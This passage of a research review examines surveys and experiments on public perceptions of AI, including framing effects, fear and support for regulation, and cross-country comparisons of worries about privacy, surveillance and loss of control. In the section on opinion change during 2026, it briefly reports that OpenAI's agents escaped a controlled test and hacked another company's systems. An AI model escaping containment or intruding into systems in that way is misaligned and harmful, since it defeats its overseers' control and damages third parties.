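The companion video led people to attribute more mental capacities to the models, but hardly anyone thought the models had bodily states. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers were drawing their own conclusions. The machine and tool videos made no clear difference to these ratings, perhaps because most people already saw chatbots as machines or tools. Companion viewers also trusted the models' answers less than tool viewers did (4.31 versus 4.77 out of 7). The experiment tested only how portrayals of AI change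 people's views of it, and Chen and colleagues did not ask about fear or regulation. Seeing AI as a companion is also closer to seeing it as a mind than as an agent.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording more strictly in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They edited published texts about language models and recommendation systems (software that suggests films or products), making two versions of each text with the same content. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The 718 American participants each read seven or eight pages in one of the two styles. Before and after reading, they answered questions on topics including whether humans might become unable to turn off advanced AI.

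The researchers compared how well the answers fitted two hypotheses: that human-like wording has an effect and that it has none. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of loss of control and how much responsibility readers gave the AI itself for harm. The European Parliament's panel had warned that human-like language may lead people to blame the machine, but this experiment found no sign of that. For language models alone, the evidence on loss of control was inconclusive.

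Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. After a single reading session, they were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Even in this group, it was unclear whether views on loss of control changed, possibly because the group was small or because Hou and colleagues asked different questions on this topic before and after the reading.

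The Corion experiments changed what the machine did, while Hou and colleagues changed only the verbs used to describe AI. Together, the results suggest that people would be more alarmed by a news report of an AI system switching itself back on than by a journalist writing that a chatbot "thinks".

### From fear to rules

The evidence that fear leads people to want rules is mostly correlational. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 1,099 US adults to the 2023 AIMS survey. They measured perceived risk by averaging responses to four statements about harm from AI, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Among people with similar backgrounds and similar trust in government, AI companies and AI itself, those one standard deviation higher on perceived risk were 0.49 higher on support for slowing AI down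 and 0.59 higher on support for bans, including one on AI smarter than humans.

Perceived risk was a better predictor of support than any of the trust measures. But people who trusted the government more were more supportive of both kinds of restriction, and people who trusted AI technologies more were less supportive. Two equally worried people may therefore want different amounts of regulation, depending on whether they trust the government to provide it.

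*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) included a survey question closer to loss of control. Among respondents who thought current regulation was not strict enough, 59.8% were strongly concerned that AI is uncontrollable, compared with 28.7% of those who thought it appropriate. This fits the hypothesis, but the fear could also come from believing that nobody is regulating AI properly. Even among respondents who called current regulation too strict, 72.9% supported legal requirements for AI. Support this broad reveals little about which requirements a person wants.

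A conjoint experiment gives a better idea of what rules people want because it makes them choose. Respondents choose between packages whose features researchers vary at random, which shows how much each feature matters. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each for the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

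Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed for safety. This effect was about four times that of having governments write the rules or of applying them internationally. The preference for safety was stronger among people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity, those who found its consequences unpredictable, and those who expected it to affect them badly.

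How risky and unpredictable people think AI is therefore predicts which rules they choose. But Lundgren and Tallberg randomly assigned the features of the proposals, not people's fears, so they cannot show that fear caused the preference. Their question about unpredictability was also about AI's consequences for society, which makes it a poor measure of whether people see AI as an agent. Someone could find the effects of social media unpredictable without believing that the software has goals.

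The three settings offer a rough test of whether different dangers lead people to want different rules, since AI in policing raises worries about surveillance and AI in warfare raises worries about human control. Respondents' preference for safety was about equally strong in all three, but their views on who should make the rules varied. They favoured governments over firms in policing and warfare but had no clear preference in the workplace, and they favoured international rules most strongly in warfare. But the settings differ in many other ways, and people may want international rules for military AI simply because wars cross borders. "Safety" was also a single option, so respondents never had to choose between a limit on data collection and a requirement to keep AI under human control.

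### What campaigners have tried

Campaigners want to know which descriptions of AI lead people to support a particular law, and the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) addresses this question. The institute, a US think tank that advises nonprofits on how to talk about social problems, wants the public to pay more attention to bias in AI and the harm it does to marginalised communities.

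The institute finds that people who regard AI as an objective tool tend to blame harm on whoever used it. They want to control individual "bad actors" and see less need to regulate the industry. In this way, seeing AI as a tool might lead people to worry about misuse, although the institute did not test that link in an experiment.

The research tested 32 short messages in three survey experiments with 7,867 US adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Each participant read one message or none. Some messages defined AI, others compared it to an echo or an amplifier, and others appealed to justice or described a system that the powerful had rigged. Participants then answered questions about policies, including limits on the personal data that companies may hold, independent audits of training data and a new federal regulator for AI.

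The FrameWorks Institute reports no effect of any message on support for any of these policies. The results it does report concern beliefs:

| Message | Belief | Change compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are involved at every stage of AI (two versions) | AI does not need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |

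The changes are modest, and the effect of one of the two versions of the message about human involvement did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. With so many messages and several outcomes for each, a few results would pass that threshold by chance.

The institute's interviews and focus groups seem to support the hypothesis more. After reading that AI amplifies bias, interviewees suggested government regulation, better training for programmers and notices on AI that uses biased information. Other participants, who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over, seemed reassured by a statement that AI is not conscious. But there was no comparison group, and people may tell an interviewer what they think the interviewer wants to hear.

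These participants also seem to have confused having a mind with being an agent, much as Corion's readers did when they assumed that a machine with feelings was autonomous. A campaign stressing that AI is not conscious might therefore make people less afraid of losing control of AI without informing them about whether humans can control it.

### Do the effects last?

The experiments measured people's reactions soon after they read or watched something, while a law may take years to pass. Chen and colleagues repeated their study nine months later with 604 new participants, and the companion video again made people see more of a mind in language models. This replicates the effect but doesn't show whether it lasts in any one person.

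Their second study also suggests that some of this effect may fade. Some participants rated the models' capacities only after answering eight factual questions with the help of a fictitious chatbot, whose replies were sometimes wrong or contradictory. Among those who had watched the companion video, the average rating for cognitive capacities was 5.41 after this task, compared with 5.83 among those who had not yet done it. A few minutes with an unreliable chatbot can apparently lower people's opinion of what the models can do. Using a highly capable one might raise it, but the study did not test that.

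Familiarity with the subject may also limit how much people's fears change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard. People who already knew more changed their estimates less. The audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group, so the size of the shift is weak evidence of how the wider public would respond.

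Hou and colleagues point out that a difference too small to detect after one reading might build up as people encounter the same language repeatedly. It might equally cancel out, since most people hear AI described as a tool in one place and as a threat in another.

The Corion experiments come closest to tracing the link between how people see AI, what they fear and which laws they want, because the same people rated Corion's autonomy, the harm from AI and the proposed bans, though all in a single sitting. In an exploratory analysis of experiment 4, Pauketat and colleagues found preliminary evidence that the descriptions increased fear by making Corion seem more autonomous, but no evidence that this in turn increased support for bans.

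None of these studies followed participants over time or had them choose between a privacy law and a law to prevent loss of control of AI. A direct test would randomly assign people to read about AI as a watcher or an agent, then measure their fears of surveillance and loss of control separately. Participants would then say whether lawmakers should prioritize limiting data collection or requiring developers to prove they can shut down their systems, and answer the same question again a few months later.

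## Do Americans fear misuse and surveillance more than loss of control?

When pollsters make Americans choose, more worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. It is harder to say whether Americans also fear surveillance more than loss of control, because pollsters rarely ask them to compare the two.

The best evidence on misuse comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30. It found that 52% of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% said unprompted that they expected neither. The poll also found that 38% were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That 73% total includes people who worry more about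 human misuse than about autonomous AI.

These results don't conflict. Someone who expects terrorists to design a virus with AI can be very concerned about human survival and still choose "humans". Even if everyone who chose agents was among the 73% concerned about survival, they would make up only 45% of that group (33 ÷ 73), so most of the group did not choose agents. The poll also followed widely reported warnings about rogue agents, when fear of them was probably higher than usual.

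The choice is a poor measure of concern about surveillance, since few people would describe an employer reading staff messages as harm to humanity. It is also only a rough measure of fear of losing control, because an agent can do harm even when people can still shut it off. And some of the 52% may fear agents almost as much as they fear people.

### Four kinds of question

Most polls compare fears through ratings, forced choices, rankings or open questions.

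When respondents rate risks one at a time, they can call every risk serious, so both privacy and loss of control tend to score high. In a forced choice, they have to say which of two risks worries them more. Loss of control tends to do worse in this format because many people consider it terrible but unlikely, and respondents can't choose privacy if the pollster leaves it out. In a ranking, respondents compare a longer list of risks, so the result depends on which other risks are listed.

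Respondents to an open question have to think of a risk themselves instead of choosing from a list. That probably makes them more likely to mention privacy, because many people have seen advertisements that seemed to be based on too much personal information, while hardly anyone has dealt with an AI system that resisted being shut down.

### What ratings show about control

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. About eight in ten said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the US government, and about as many said the same of protecting American workers. Respondents could rate both goals extremely important, so the poll cannot show which they would choose if the two conflicted. The other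 goals Labow describes are innovation, competition with other countries and limiting environmental harm. Privacy is not among them, so the poll is not evidence that Americans put control above privacy.

"Human control" can also mean something ordinary. An earlier release with the same main title, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reported a March poll of 1,397 adults. It found that 80% would not take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor, and 81% would want a human to also read medical scans even if an AI tool had proved more accurate than humans. People with these views would naturally tell AP-NORC that human control is important, whether or not they had worried about an AI that nobody could switch off.

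Small differences in wording can greatly change how many people seem to fear the worst outcomes from AI. The table below compares Quinnipiac's September result with polls reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* and The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

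| What respondents said | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | About two-thirds | The Express Tribune |
| It is somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% | Android Central |
| It is likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | The Argument |

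A person who sees a 5% chance of extinction could reasonably call it unlikely and still be "very concerned" about it. The gap between 53% and 27% is harder to explain, since both polls asked about likelihood. Possible reasons are that The Argument surveyed only registered voters and that "extinct" may sound more final than "destroy".

People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. In the poll that Android Central reported, 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, but 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least 24% must therefore have called both outcomes likely. Many of them were probably agreeing with each statement as it came, although someone could defend holding both views. The 63% figure is one of the few direct measures of expected loss of control, and it is probably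 too high.

The answer options also affect the results. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 63% in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults in February. Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose. Excluding those respondents would raise Pew's figure to 75%.

Offering a middle option also affects the results, according to Roser (2026) in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. When Pew asked in June whether people were more concerned or more excited about AI, 37% chose the answer in between and only 9% were more excited. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, 34% said more good. All five surveys Roser compared found more negative views than positive ones, so the general direction doesn't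 depend on the wording.

### What ratings show about privacy

Americans agree more about privacy than about almost any other effect of AI. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 71% thought the increased use of AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% thought their information would become more secure.

The same survey has some evidence that this worry affects behaviour. About half of adults said they did not use chatbots, and 54% of these non-users, or more than a quarter of all adults, gave concern about how their personal information would be used as a major reason. Lack of interest was a more common reason, at 60%, and people may also come up with reasons for a habit afterwards. Still, avoiding a product suggests stronger concern than only reporting a worry in a survey.

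Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked what impact AI would have on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. Personal privacy and data security had the worst result:

| Area | Expect a negative impact | Expect a positive impact |
|---|---|---|
| Personal privacy and data security | 69% | 6% |
| Children's safety online | 61% | 11% |
| Employment and jobs | 58% | 12% |
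| Accuracy of online news and information | 51% | 12% |
| The economy | 38% | 19% |
| Medical research | 16% | 57% |

Annenberg asked about the economy and medical research in February and March, and about the other four areas in June and July, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little. Privacy's lead over jobs is more reliable because the same people answered both questions.

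Much of the public may answer questions about AI from one general feeling, as Brauner and colleagues' German data suggested, but privacy is partly an exception in the Annenberg results. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative impact on the United States, compared with 29% of heavy users, who used it nearly every day. Almost equal shares of the two groups, 68% and 69%, expected it to harm privacy. Non-users were more likely to choose "very negative" (51% against 39%), so general feeling still has some influence on answers about privacy.

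Neither Annenberg's survey nor Pew's published February results include a question about loss of control. Annenberg's 69% and AP-NORC's eight in ten don't show that Americans care more about control, because the first is the share who predict a harm and the second is the share who endorse a goal. If AP-NORC had asked whether protecting privacy should be a priority, eight in ten might well have said yes too.

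### Thirteen challenges in 2019

An older survey did include both privacy and something close to loss of control. In *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans about 13 challenges that AI might pose. The research centre behind the survey published a fuller report, GovAI (2019), in January of that year, almost four years before ChatGPT.

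Each survey respondent saw five of the challenges, chosen at random. They estimated the chance that each would affect large numbers of people within ten years and rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage it. The ranking comes from averaging these answers, as respondents didn't rank the challenges directly. The table gives averages for eight challenges, calculated from the weighted responses in GovAI's *Topline questionnaire* and excluding people who didn't know.

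| Challenge | Type of harm | Average estimated chance of affecting many Americans |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted surveillance | Privacy and surveillance | 70% |
| Fake and harmful content online | Misuse | 70% |
| Data privacy | Privacy and surveillance | 68% |
| AI cyber attacks | Misuse | 67% |
| Unemployment caused by automation | Economic | 62% |
| AI acting against its users' values | Misalignment | 60% |
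| Autonomous weapons | Misuse, possibly loss of control | 54% |
| Failure of critical AI systems | Accident | 54% |

GovAI's report put the first four challenges in the top group for likelihood and importance combined, misalignment in the second group, and critical failures in the third. Surveillance and privacy therefore ranked clearly above the risks closest to loss of control, but level with misuse.

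Respondents rated the 13 challenges similarly, with each averaging between "somewhat" and "very" important. Ratings varied more by age than by challenge. 85% of Americans over 73 considered each issue very important, compared with 40% of those under 38.

One result helps explain why loss of control ranks low in such lists. People rated critical failures as less important than misalignment, even though the question about critical failures mentioned accidents that could kill at least 10% of humanity, while the example of misalignment was a system physically harming people. GovAI suggests that respondents gave less weight to risks they considered unlikely. If so, they ranked critical failures low because they doubted one would happen soon, and they could still have become alarmed if it started to look likely. GovAI also notes that the news media were widely covering privacy, surveillance, cyber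 attacks and online manipulation at the time. The ranking may have reflected that coverage, which was very different from the headlines of September 2026.

### Privacy harm without a criminal

Polls often combine privacy with misuse, although the two can require different laws. Annenberg's category "personal privacy and data security" covers both a company that legally builds customer profiles and a thief who steals those profiles. A limit on data collection would restrict the company, but the theft is already illegal.

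For *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026), Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, asked people to choose between a statement about AI's benefits and one about its risks. In 2026, 60% of people aged 18 to 24 chose the risks, but only 37% of those aged 25 to 34 did. The risk statement listed loss of privacy and data abuse alongside other harms, so the results don't show which harms persuaded people to choose it.

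Pollsters can ask about these fears separately, as GovAI did with data privacy, surveillance, cyber attacks and manipulation. But GovAI's description of cyber attacks included hackers stealing sensitive information, which overlaps with data privacy.

People can also worry about privacy without opposing surveillance. In Quinnipiac's March poll, Americans split almost evenly on whether the military should use AI in surveillance for security purposes, with 45% in favour and 44% against. Among Generation Z, whom Quinnipiac defines as adults born from 1997 on, 58% were against it, while 53% of baby boomers were in favour. Since 71% in Pew's survey expected their information to become less secure, some people must worry about their data and still accept AI surveillance for security. Lawmakers would be reading too much into the Pew figure if they took it as a mandate to restrict state surveillance.

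### Jobs, electricity bills and other worries

High concern about AI has not made it a leading issue for many voters. The Argument, an opinion magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. While 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI, which leaves only about 2% who did both. Roughly two-thirds of those who listed AI must therefore have had a reason other than expecting extinction.

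This is an extreme case of the gap between concern and salience. One explanation is that people expect the harm to fall on someone else, or to come much later. The same pattern appears with jobs, a more familiar risk. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it would make their own job obsolete. In a Fox News poll, 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation and 21% thought it helped. When asked about their own lives, 30% thought it hurt, 26% thought it helped, and 43% saw no difference.

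Americans also seem to worry less about loss of control than about jobs. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, July 2026) reported that when voters were asked whether economic disruption or AI escaping human control worried them more, they leaned toward economic disruption. The foundation is a think tank, and the article describes its author's own polling without giving percentages, so this is weak evidence on its own. It does fit Quinnipiac's finding, in which more people also chose the more familiar danger.

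A different list of answers can also make jobs look less important. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a poll in which 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job losses. The two answers about electricity together drew more than half of the responses. Surveillance might do just as well if a pollster offered two kinds of surveillance and one kind of job loss.

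Open-ended questions avoid this problem. Pew's February survey asked people for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, followed by robots and science fiction at 8%. Only 1% named scams, fraud or impersonation, and less than 0.5% named AI agents. None of Pew's categories was about surveillance or privacy, and none of Cheng and colleagues' metaphors described AI as watching people. But both questions were about how people picture AI. When people are asked an open-ended question about their concerns, as in *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, they often mention privacy.

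### Who ran the poll, and whom they asked

Some of these figures come from organisations with a stake in the answer. In *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, published by the Rainey Center, a policy group, Harbath reports that 81% of voters considered it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for "AI regulation and job protection". A voter who wanted job protection but had no opinion on regulation would still have had good reason to agree. The figure therefore shows that voters want candidates to take AI seriously, but not what they want regulated.

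How a poll recruits its sample can matter even more than who sponsors it. Roser left out polls that let anyone sign up, and gives an example of how they can mislead. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, only 3% did. Quinnipiac, Pew, Annenberg and AP-NORC all use random recruitment, so their figures deserve more weight than most of the others here.

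### Did opinion change during 2026?

Americans became much more negative about AI over several years, but their answers to most of the repeated poll questions changed little during 2026. In April 2025, 44% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. This rose to 55% in March 2026 and was 53% in September, too small a change from March to distinguish from chance. Between the last two polls, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. The incident apparently didn't make people expect more harm in daily life, though it might have changed their views on loss of control, which this question does not measure.

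Annenberg found similar stability earlier in the year. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country was 42% in February and March and 39% in June and July. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people both times, so the stability can't be due to a different mix of respondents. Many people changed their answers, as the correlation between their first and second answers was only 0.64, but the changes largely cancelled out.

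Concern about AI may have grown in the autumn. Reuters (2026), in *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high*, reported that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society in September, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. Each poll has a margin of error of about three points, and the margin for the difference between them is about four, so the rise could be chance. Gallup (2026) found a larger change over a full year, as the share expecting AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79%.

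National averages can also hide changes within one group. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar divide, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. Yet Labow found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise human control.

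None of these series tracks fear of surveillance and fear of loss of control separately, so they cannot show whether one grew relative to the other during the year. The largest shift Annenberg recorded was in opposition to new data centres in people's own area, which rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, while people's expectations of AI hardly changed.

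## How do these fears differ between countries?

People in wealthy Western countries are generally more negative about AI than people in most emerging economies, and more of them expect it to reduce their privacy. Fear of losing control is widespread in the rich countries where pollsters have asked about it, but comparable figures from poorer countries are scarce.

Even the general mood about AI depends on the question asked. In September 2026, Gallup and Pew each published a survey of 37 countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them. Pew's account of its own survey, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), stressed pessimism about jobs and inequality. In most of Pew's countries, more people were concerned than excited, according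 to a Russian news summary, *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (АПН, 2026). The two lists of countries may differ, but the wording probably matters more. Someone can feel positive about AI overall and still be more concerned than excited about its growing role in daily life.

### What the surveys asked

Neither headline tells us which harms people have in mind, and most international surveys are little better.

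GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* and The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describe a large 2026 poll by Public First, a British research firm. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* presents the results of a poll by Mandate that compared the United States and the United Kingdom with seven other European countries. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report Pew's 2025 survey in *How People Around the World View AI*. Ipsos (2025) tabulated a survey it ran with Carleton University and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, both in Canada. The oldest of the five surveys is the *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, which the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, commissioned before the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

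| Survey | Countries and sample | Date | Reported result on privacy or surveillance | Reported result on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, in GZERO Media and The Next Web | 15 countries, over 18,000 people | 2026 | Importance of keeping data in one's own country | Loss of human control among the most common fears |
| Ipsos | 16 countries, 13,515 people | Published October 2025 | Whether AI will increase or reduce personal privacy | Only trust in superintelligent AI |
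| Pew, in Poushter and colleagues | 25 countries, about 33,000 people | January to June 2025 | None | None |
| Mandate, in Social Europe | 9 countries, nearly 14,000 people | No date given | None | None |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | 9 countries, 10,163 people | 9 to 13 October 2023 | Usefulness of surveillance footage for detecting crime | Worry about humans losing control of AI |

None of these results compares fear of surveillance directly with fear of losing control. Pew has the strongest samples of the five, but its main questions covered only awareness of AI, concern or excitement about it, and trust in various governments to regulate it.

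### Who expects AI to reduce privacy?

The Ipsos survey has the clearest privacy questions. Ipsos asked people how concerned they were about their online privacy and whether AI would increase personal privacy, reduce it or make no difference.

| Region | Concerned about online privacy | AI will reduce privacy | No impact | AI will increase privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 84% | 51% | 34% | 15% |
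| Europe | 75% | 46% | 35% | 20% |
| Latin America | 82% | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| Africa | 97% | 33% | 22% | 45% |
| Asia-Pacific | 87% | 31% | 39% | 30% |
| Average of all countries | 84% | 39% | 34% | 27% |

Concern about online privacy does not go together with concern about AI's effect on it. Almost all the African respondents worried about their privacy online, and 77% were very concerned, yet more of them expected AI to improve privacy than to harm it. Europeans were the least worried about online privacy but the second most likely to expect AI to reduce it. People can evidently care a great deal about privacy without picturing AI as something that watches them. Ipsos did not ask for reasons, but some of the African respondents may have been thinking of criminals stealing their data and hoped that AI would stop them. Others may have misread an "increase" in privacy as an increase in its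 importance.

Hampson, Samson and Simpson (2025) write in *Ipsos Global Survey* that Europeans fear AI's demand for data will make surveillance easier. That may be true, but the survey question mentioned only "personal privacy". A European who expected a chatbot company to leak customer records would have given the same answer as one who expected the police to track protesters.

In Public First's poll, over 75% of people considered it important that their data stay within their country's borders. This worry is about who holds the data, so a law requiring local storage would satisfy it without limiting what a government may collect domestically. The worry also has little influence on what people do. Nineteen percent of non-Americans said they did not trust an American model, but The Next Web reports that most people who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

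Across the nine countries in the 2023 British survey, respondents rated detecting crime with surveillance footage and diagnosing illness as the two most useful applications of AI. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found that people tend to be more sceptical of AI when they see it as threatening civil liberties, as in security or surveillance. Both results make sense if people judge surveillance by its stated purpose, because "detecting crime" describes a benefit and leaves out the loss of privacy for everyone else on the footage.

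### Who fears losing control?

In nearly all of the nine countries in the 2023 survey, more than half of respondents worried about humans losing control of AI. Majorities also worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the survey does not show that loss of control stood out. All nine countries were wealthy. The survey took place less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so its results are a baseline rather than a measure of current opinion.

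Public First's poll is more recent and includes emerging economies such as India, Nigeria and Vietnam. Loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common concerns, along with job losses and misuse, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control". But GZERO Media gives no breakdown of this fear by country. Slightly more than a third of respondents included AI development among their biggest worries for the next five years, more than included immigration or energy security. That suggests far higher salience than in The Argument's poll, where 6% of American voters listed AI as one of their top two issues. Part of the difference probably comes from asking about the next five years, which prompts people to think about future problems rather than current expenses.

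Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* pools results from different pollsters. Across 12 questions in 10 countries, an average of 61.6% of respondents expressed concern about superintelligence and loss of control. The average across 13 questions about extinction or catastrophic risk was 49.2%. Because the pollsters worded their questions differently, these averages give only a rough idea of the level of concern and can't show which country is most afraid.

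The Ipsos survey offers an indirect comparison between regions through its questions about trust in "narrow" AI, which does specific tasks, and "artificial super intelligence", which could surpass humans at nearly all tasks.

| Region | Trust narrow AI | Trust superintelligent AI | Share of trust lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 36% | 21% | 42% |
| Europe | 44% | 28% | 36% |
| Latin America | 52% | 43% | 17% |
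| Africa | 73% | 64% | 12% |
| Asia-Pacific | 52% | 46% | 12% |

The last column divides the fall in trust by the starting level, which partly removes differences in general mood. North Americans and Europeans lose a much larger share of their trust as the imagined system becomes more capable. Hampson and colleagues think terms such as "super intelligence" evoke machines beyond human control. The pattern fits a stronger fear of losing control in the West, but people may also distrust superintelligence because they doubt it would work or dislike the companies trying to build it.

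South Korea shows why a country's overall concern about AI is a poor substitute for measuring each fear. In Pew's 2025 survey, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share in the 25 countries, while 61% felt both equally. Yet in 2026, according to АПН, 76% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, tied with Australia for the highest share among Pew's countries, and 54% expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor, the highest share of all. In the 2023 survey, 56% of South Koreans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, the highest share among the nine publics, compared with 40% of Germans.

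### How large is the gap between rich and poor countries?

In Public First's poll, the United States and Canada had the most negative views of AI's effect on society, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria had the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Gallup calls a similar pattern in its own data the "Paradox of the Worried West", as Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*.

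Other surveys fit this division less well. In Pew's 2025 data, 48% of people in Brazil were mainly concerned about AI, almost the same as in the United States (50%), while Germany (29%) and Japan (28%) were slightly below Kenya (31%). GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) found strong concern about AI's dangers among 40% of people in both India and the United States and 39% in Indonesia and South Africa, but fewer than one in five in parts of Europe and Asia. Western countries also differed from one another in Mandate's results, with half of Americans and 46% of Britons saying AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% in continental Europe.

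Attitudes to AI also vary much less between countries than within them. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, analysed 2024 data from the International Social Survey Programme, which asked people in 29 countries about AI taking jobs, driverless cars and robotic surgery. Country accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes. At 6%, a typical country's average would differ from the overall average by about a quarter of the standard deviation among all respondents (√0.06 ≈ 0.24), which is close to what psychologists call a small effect. The Philippines had the highest concern on all three questions, which again does not fit a division between worried rich countries and hopeful poor ones. None of the questions was about surveillance or loss of control, so country may matter more for those.

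### Why might wealthier countries worry more?

Hampson and colleagues attribute the gap to expected benefits. In emerging economies, they write, people see AI as a way to improve access to healthcare, public services and financial services, while in advanced economies they associate it with job losses, biased algorithms and disinformation. This is plausible, but hope for jobs can't be a large part of it. Nigeria was the only country in Pew's 2026 survey where more people expected AI to create jobs than to destroy them, and only by 27% to 26%. People could also expect benefits because they are already optimistic about AI. Someone who likes AI may assume that it will improve most things, including privacy, which could be why so many African respondents told Ipsos that it would improve privacy.

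Trust in government is a better-supported explanation. In Pew's 2025 survey, 89% of Indians and 72% of Israelis trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and only 19% and 21% were mainly concerned about AI. Among Greeks, only 22% trusted their country to do so, and 47% were mainly concerned. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on several surveys including the Ipsos AI Monitor, finds that Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. Poushter and colleagues also found that individuals who were more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. But these answers may have little to do with AI policy. Fewer than half of Indians had heard even a little about AI, so many of the 89% were probably expressing general confidence in their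 government.

Trust may calm people's fears, but it does not seem to reduce their demand for rules. In the Ipsos survey, 82% agreed that their government needed to do more to regulate AI. Agreement varied little by region, from 80% in North America and Latin America to 86% in Africa, the region with the most trust in AI. This fits poorly with the idea that fear leads to demand for rules, though it is consistent with Bullock and colleagues' finding that Americans who trusted their government more were also more supportive of restrictions on AI. Many respondents may also have agreed simply because they tend to agree with survey statements, as Americans seem to do in similar polls.

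People's experience of surveillance ought to influence their fear of it. Hampson and colleagues compare the current unease about AI with the reaction to Edward Snowden's 2013 revelation that the US National Security Agency was secretly collecting people's communications. That history might explain why Americans and Europeans expect AI to reduce privacy, but not why Europeans are less worried about online privacy than anyone else in the survey. A proper test would be to ask the same people whether anyone had watched them or misused their data, and then what they expected from AI.

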